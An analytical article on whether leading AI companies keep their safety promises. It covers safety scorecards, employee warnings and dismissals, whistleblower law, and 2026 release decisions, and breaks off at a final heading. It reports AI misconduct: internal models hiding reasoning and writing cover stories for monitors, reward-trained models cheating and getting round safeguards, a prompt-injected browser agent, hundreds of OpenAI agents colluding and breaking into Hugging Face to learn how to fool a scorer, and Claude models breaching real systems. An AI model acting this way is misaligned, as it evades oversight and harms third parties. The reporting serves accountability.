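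The finding that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less on safety than their rhetoric suggests is based more on their political conduct than on their product launches. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's lobbying, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. They noted that Elon Musk had personally supported an earlier California bill, while xAI stayed silent on most policy questions.

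Opposing rules that would also bind rivals can be a sign of bad faith, but a company may oppose a particular bill because it is badly drafted or because the company prefers a national law. None of these examples shows a company releasing a model it had promised to hold back.

### Can companies show that they kept their word to the White House?

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, using documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

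The average company met about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83%, and Apple last with four, or 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which the researchers say the market encourages. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reported safety evaluations. This is roughly what we would expect if the critics were right, although some of the other 11 companies develop few models of their own and so had less to evaluate.

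Companies did worst on securing model weights. The average score was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the introduction and 100% in the detailed table. Whichever score is correct, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no evidence of any of the three measures the researchers looked for: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

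These companies may still protect their weights well. Publishing security details can help a thief, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

The highest average, 92% for watermarking, overstates how much companies do. Companies whose models produce no sound or images got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight companies whose models do produce sound or images averaged 84%.

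### How weights change a ranking

Google met 23 of the 30 indicators and Microsoft 22, so Google leads by 77% to 73%. This method gives the most influence to the commitments with the most indicators, and the number ranges from two to seven. One could argue instead that the companies made eight promises and that each should count equally. Google and Microsoft have the same marks on three commitments and differ on these five:

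| Commitment | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangers | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Publishing reports on models | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Google scores higher than Microsoft when every indicator counts equally, at 3.3 percentage points each, because it is ahead on three indicators and behind on two. Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when each of the eight commitments counts equally, at 12.5 points each. Its extra mark for rewarding outsiders is then worth half of a commitment, or 6.3 points, while Google's extra mark for publishing reports is worth only a seventh, or 1.8 points.

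Both methods are defensible, and nothing about either company has changed, so small differences in rank are unreliable. But no reasonable choice of weights would put Apple ahead of OpenAI, which has at least as many marks on every commitment.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research nonprofit SaferAI, assesses what companies promise, not whether they keep their promises. It scores 12 frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Emirati company G42 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

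The marks are low partly because the standard is high. It is drawn from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. To estimate what AI companies could manage today, SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best mark earned on each criterion, which was higher than any real company's score.

For each dimension, the study reports the ceiling and how far the median falls below it. For risk treatment, which covers a company's safeguards and how it monitors them, the ceiling is 54% and the median is 33 percentage points lower, at 21%.

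| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Gap (points) | Median | Best real company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 55 | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 33 | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 31 | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 22 | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |

A company that copied its peers' best provisions would score 54% overall, three times the median, which weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to write a better framework. The gap is largest in governance, where a company can improve without a scientific breakthrough by appointing a risk officer or hiring an auditor. However, some of the best provisions come from companies with less at stake. G42 earned 90% for promising annual external audits, but it does not compete with OpenAI and Anthropic to release the most capable model, so an unfavourable audit would probably harm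 it less.

On some criteria, even the highest scores were close to zero. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get round them. The invented rule, which requires blocking 99 of every 100 hacking requests, is stricter in this respect than any of the 12 real frameworks. All 12 companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report.

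The order of the top two again depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic is one point ahead of OpenAI because of its lead in governance, which counts for 25% of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the pause commitment. Anthropic's present wording on pausing would presumably score worse, because SaferAI gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

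SaferAI's study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the AI Safety Index places Google DeepMind well ahead. The results differ because the scorecards measure different things. SaferAI assessed only the companies' safety frameworks, and found Meta's more explicit about how a model might cause a catastrophe. The Index also considers research, model cards and harm to users. Where the two agree about frameworks, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be, because the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for that domain.

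### Agents without safety reports

People increasingly use models through agents, programs that let a model browse websites, edit files or buy things for them. The AI Agent Index records what developers disclose about these products. Researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 leading agents, as of the end of 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (February 2026).

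Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no third-party test data for 23. The researchers found no public information for about 15% of all entries, and for 64% of the safety entries on agents built into web browsers. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said developers were much more open about what their agents could do than about their safety, which suggested "a weaker form of safety washing".

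All four system cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the other agents outside China run on those companies' models, and their developers may think the model's own card is enough. Staufer disagrees, because an agent's tools, memory and planning produce behaviour that tests of the model alone can miss. In 2025, for example, security researchers hijacked a browser agent by placing malicious instructions on a web page.

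That is a good reason to test agents separately, but an empty entry does not show that a developer skipped those tests. The figures are also almost a year old, and these products change quickly.

### What a grade cannot show

Public documents are excellent evidence of what a company has promised or disclosed. Reading every framework, for example, is enough to establish whether any of them contains a measurable target for safeguards. The documents are much weaker evidence of what a company does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. A scorecard based only on frameworks would still give xAI credit for that commitment.

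A company may also do more than it publishes, either to protect its security or because its lawyers fear that every written promise creates a liability. Chinese developers are especially hard to score, because they may follow government rules and technical standards where American developers publish voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still lost marks for having no published framework.

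Since graders reward documents, a company can improve its grade by writing more of them. The Index lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". A new document does not make a model safer by itself, but it gives employees, journalists and courts something to compare with the company's conduct. xAI's breach of its limit on lying became known only because the company had published both the limit and the test result.

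Some of the reviewers who award the grades are critical of the companies. Russell, one of the seven, says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls their lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", according to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute campaigns for regulation, and in February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign in the United States. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's press release for the winter edition, quotes its president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants".

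Two of the Index's 37 indicators concern the Institute's own activities. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, listed among the Institute's projects, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the information-sharing domain equally, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. That is very little, but more than the 0.02 points that separate OpenAI from a C+. An index described as independent would be more convincing without these two indicators.

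The reviewers' opinions probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank, since a strict panel marks every company down. A reader who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated can leave out the existential safety grades. Anthropic would then rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, while Google DeepMind would stay at a C, so the ranking would not change. A panel of industry engineers might be more lenient, but it would have interests of its own.

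### How the companies responded

Few companies have answered their grades in any detail. After the winter edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automated message. The other six did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

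Mistral, which came last in the summer, made a more substantial objection, telling Axios that the Index penalises developers who release their models' weights. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from training the safeguards out of a model. That is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised at Seoul to produce one and had not done so when SaferAI assessed the company.

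Some companies rated themselves more highly than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it, but said this did not prove the company had met them all.

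Tegmark believes the grades are changing how companies behave. He told Fortune (2025) that four of the five American companies now answered the survey, all except Meta, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as progress. In the summer 2026 survey, Meta answered but xAI did not, so the total stayed at four. The scores modestly support his view. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Google DeepMind gained 0.25 points and OpenAI 0.18, with both gains made by the winter edition, while Anthropic gained 0.02.

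## What employees have said, and what happened to them

Scorecards depend mostly on what companies publish, but employees see test results that are left out of model cards and hear the arguments about whether to launch. If a company broke the invented rule by releasing a model that had broken into five practice networks, its employees would probably be the first to know.

How much weight an insider's account deserves depends on the claim. If an engineer reports that a model got into five networks before its release, others could check that against the company's logs. If the same engineer adds that executives released the model to beat a rival, the claim is more credible if the engineer was at the meeting where they made the decision. An employee who predicts that AI will kill everyone has seen newer models than the public has, but has no direct knowledge of what will happen.

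Most employees also know only part of what their company does. OpenAI has moved some of its risk analysts into the teams that build the models, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. That puts the analysts closer to the engineering but may leave fewer people who see all the risks together.

Insiders have interests too. Some former employees work for a competitor or a campaign group, and some have a grievance. Current employees often own shares, and a public warning could lower their value. People who leave happy seldom write open letters, so public statements overrepresent the unhappy. A warning deserves more weight if the person lost something by giving it.

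### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company gave the team four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". Unlike most safety promises, this one included a number, and it committed computing power that every other team wanted.

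The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, a fixed amount. If the company had 100 units then and 500 two years later, the team's 20 units would be only 4% of the total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to getting even that amount and that leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

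Sutskever and Leike had resigned earlier that month. According to Fortune (2024), several colleagues who worked on safety had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

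OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years, so it could no longer make up the shortfall in the team's computing power. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which gave him a stake in how OpenAI was seen, but Altman's reply makes it hard to dismiss his complaint as a rival's. The case supports the critics' argument better than most because any chips Leike's team used were unavailable to ChatGPT's customers.

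That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that, by his own count, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left within several months. The count is weak evidence of why they left, because safety researchers, like other AI researchers, get attractive offers elsewhere.

### The right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it, and released most former employees from the promise.

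In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In the summary given by Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, they asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks.
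2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, because a company cannot easily let every employee decide which of its secrets the public needs to know, and a mistaken disclosure could help an attacker. But if the company alone decides when the other channels have failed, an employee with a real warning has nowhere to take it.

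Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. They had said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, so the lack of detail could mean either that they had little to report or that they could not safely say more. OpenAI said at the time that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. A week earlier, it had formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own board members, VentureBeat reported.

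### Resignations in 2026

In mid-February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at leading AI companies had publicly quit within a single week. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He described pressure to set aside what mattered most, but did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong.

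Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's published principles, but feared that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. She was worried about the manipulation of users, who have told the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages, rather than about catastrophe. She applied the critics' general argument to a particular product, and comparing later advertisements with the principles would test her prediction.

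Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and "serving as an informal promotional entity" for the company, according to TechBriefly (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. If his account is right, there is reason for caution about what OpenAI publishes on its products' economic effects. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told the Financial Times that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research, but this does not answer Cunningham's complaint.

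Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. Coxon, who was 27 and had also worked at OpenAI, accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build more powerful models. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he left partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. Leaving Anthropic partly over an incident involving OpenAI makes sense if the danger comes from the race as a whole, but it also makes his departure weak evidence that Anthropic broke a promise.

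### Under oath in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified before all 51 members of the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. He came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) describes their testimony.

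The headline quoted Coxon, who added that the loss of control could end in human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. The two researchers may be right to be alarmed, but neither claim is based on a measurement, and people cannot learn the true probability by working at an AI company.

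Coxon's first-hand observations were more useful. He said he had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself, that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". An outsider with access could test the last claim by measuring how many changes a person reviews, how long each review takes and how many faults get through. The companies could publish these figures without revealing much about their models.

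Kokotajlo argued that companies may not notice when their safety work has failed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", he said, and OpenAI took days to discover what they had done. He left OpenAI two years before these events, so his account of them is an informed outsider's analysis. He does have first-hand knowledge of the culture of 2024, which he and Coxon both described with the old Silicon Valley motto about moving fast and breaking things.

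Turner gave the most detailed account of a single decision. He left Google DeepMind in June over a Google contract with the Pentagon that he said placed no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed. Emails and the contract could confirm or refute almost all of this.

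If Turner is right, Google ignored a serious objection from one of its own researchers, but it did not break a promise, because it had already removed the pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles in February 2025. Turner's complaint belongs with the cases in which companies rewrote a rule before it could restrict them.

### The people who stayed

Most critics inside the companies have not resigned. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies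 to stop training new models.

Part of the difficulty is how the models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a task and receives a reward when it passes a test. If cheating earns a higher score, a more capable model gets better at cheating, including by getting round safeguards. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the model's chain of thought, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them.

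Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' thousands of employees, and Mills does not estimate how many of their colleagues agree. The sources are also anonymous, so readers cannot tell who ran the tests and who only heard about them. But leaders of both companies have said publicly that development is moving too fast for safety, which makes the general concern credible.

Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety, and several thought those leaders had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The companies' release decisions will test the employees' prediction better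 than more interviews could.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A week later the three denied wrongdoing in a four-page public letter to the company's safety bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found clear violations and a "significant breach of trust".

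Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was its technical contact, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The three have each described what OpenAI told them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
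|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she asked for its removal, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake |

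OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company shared with reporters, a research leader praised the three employees' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with their recommendations to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety researchers talk freely with outside ones.

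Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, or that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. OpenAI has not disclosed which information it says the researchers mishandled or who received it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of the coverage, reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and how it protects employees who raise concerns. METR declined to comment to NPR. The three also denied having told The Information, a technology news site, about an OpenAI technique that makes its newest models harder to monitor.

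Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it was not punishing speech. On 11 September Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it let him say so. The company's chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI also had good reason to control information about an unprecedented security incident, since careless disclosure could expose other victims or show attackers what had worked.

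Other details favour the researchers. OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, although by their accounts it gave Wang a quite different reason. All three worked on safety and had been outspoken about it. They wrote that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", which, if true, makes a violation harder to establish. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

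The dispute resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he removed what he thought was sensitive from a document about safety, then sent it to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI considered this a leak, and denied that his earlier complaints to the board about security had led to his dismissal. In both cases the company decided what counted as a secret, investigated the alleged breach and judged it.

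Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whether the October dismissals were justified. An independent investigator could probably find out quickly by comparing Korbak's messages to METR with the written policy as it stood on the day he sent them. No such review was reported in the weeks that followed. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still contained only the same two accounts.

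The secrecy does harm even if OpenAI was right. If Korbak did send METR a forbidden file, colleagues who were told so could avoid doing the same, but those who know only that he lost his job over his contact with METR may stop answering its questions. The researchers said that people still at OpenAI had become afraid to speak, and they worried that the company would use the dismissals to restrict outside auditors, which OpenAI says it will not do.

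### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Many, including California's general statute, cover reports that an employer has broken the law. That works well for fraud or illegal dumping, which legislatures have already banned. But an AI company could skip its own tests and release a dangerous model without breaking any law, and an employee who reported it would have had little protection. This gap was one of the main complaints in the "Right to Warn" letter.

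California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills it. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report either of two things if they have reasonable cause to believe it:

- the developer has violated SB 53, for example by not following the safety framework it published under the law;
- its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if they are legal.

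The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

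The law leaves out many of the people and concerns in this dispute. It does not protect an engineer whose job does not include managing these risks, and it probably does not protect an economist like Cunningham. It also does not cover Hitzig's concern about advertising. An employee who believes that AI in general is likely to end in disaster might struggle to show a specific danger from one company's activities. A breach of Anthropic's voluntary policy would not by itself violate the law, so an employee who reported one would have to rely on the danger it created for protection.

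The law also protects only disclosures made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a colleague with authority over the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. SB 53 probably did not protect Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, but it might have if the real reason was a warning he had given his managers. The 2024 signatories had asked for a channel to an independent organisation as well as to regulators, and the October dispute was largely about contact with such an organisation.

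Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect employees throughout the country who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive those rights. Like the Warner and Hawley bill on AI layoffs, it will lapse with the current Congress unless both chambers pass it first.

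Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed on the stock market. US law forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so it protects an employee who reports a belief that Anthropic has misled investors about its safety tests. OpenAI's employees will gain the same protection if it goes public. The protection depends on harm to investors, however, and a company that accurately described a dangerous model in its prospectus would not have misled them.

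### What the companies allow

Company policies can go further than the law. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised employees an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the executive in charge. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. These protections apply to voluntary promises that SB 53 covers only indirectly, but an employee who suffered retaliation would find them harder to enforce than a statute.

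By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to that year's first AI Safety Index. Publishing the policy lets job seekers compare companies' rules before they accept an offer, and lets outsiders spot missing protections. The published policy did not settle the October dispute, because the company classified the case as mishandled information. A policy on raising concerns does not help much if the company says it punished no one for raising them.

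## What release decisions show: a break-in, shelved models and delayed training

Withdrawing a model that customers are waiting for costs a company much more than publishing a whistleblowing policy, which costs almost nothing whether or not the company intends to listen to its staff. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone insincere, and they give such acts more weight than statements.

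For example, a firm that makes reliable washing machines can promise free repairs for ten years because few of its machines break, while a firm that makes bad ones would go bankrupt on the same promise. Delaying an AI model may cost a sincere company and an insincere one the same sales, but only the sincere company values the extra time to fix the model.

A delay is weaker evidence that a company is sincere about safety if the company had other reasons to delay. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. After a worrying test, a sincere company would delay its model 60% of the time, and an insincere one 10% of the time. If the company delays, the chance that it is sincere rises to about 86%. Now suppose the company also fears a lawsuit, which would make even an insincere company delay 50% of the time. The same delay then raises the chance to only about 55%.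 These figures are invented, but they show why a rival explanation can matter as much as how much the company gives up by delaying. It also matters whether the company can reverse its decision, because it may then give up much less than it announced.

Similar reasoning can count against a company. Skipping a cheap precaution is better evidence of careless priorities than skipping a ruinously expensive one.

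### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of the intrusion. The agents executed their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets.

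OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The dates below come from accounts of that report by Sabin and by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
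| 8 July | The activity at the heart of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day |

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

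Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which would be a crime for a person. Agents joined in even though they recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks.

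Three people could not read all the material, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Whether haste caused it

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' willingness to attack and OpenAI's failure to notice need separate explanations. Critics blame the race between AI companies, and Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, summed up the affair as "Greedy company makes bad choice that causes chaos".

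The willingness probably came from training. OpenAI's investigation found that the company had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by methods it never intended, which teaches them to use such methods again. Other companies train their models in similar ways and have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. OpenAI would probably still have trained agents that cheat if it had taken more time.

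Competition could still be to blame for the incidents even though many companies had them, because all of those companies are competing. No frontier company is free of commercial pressure, so there is none to compare them with.

Haste is a much more convincing explanation for OpenAI's failure to notice what was happening. Its staff had seen the forbidden behaviour in May, and they could have stopped the test on 27 June, eleven days before the July activity began. OpenAI also had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the model. After the damage was done, OpenAI extended its monitoring, and it now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It did this even though the monitoring takes substantial computing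 power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used to run the monitored models, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

In September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures.

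In these messages, executives responded to a safety objection by citing a release date, which is direct evidence of commercial pressure. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for them and knows it must improve faster. He did not dispute the exchange in that reply.

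The published account does not show whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered the July test, and a company can underestimate a model even when it is not in a hurry. METR could not resolve these doubts because its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. On the evidence so far, haste probably contributed to OpenAI not learning of the attack until a week after it happened, but it probably did not make the agents cheat.

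### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Gangwar (2026) also mentions this upload in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

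Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

These incidents are weaker evidence of commercial pressure than OpenAI's, since no published emails show anyone at Anthropic overruling a warning, and people make configuration errors even when they aren't rushed. They do count against the idea that a company with a reputation for caution will avoid such failures. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them, although it did so only after OpenAI's admission, when journalists and officials were already asking every company the same question.

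### OpenAI pauses training

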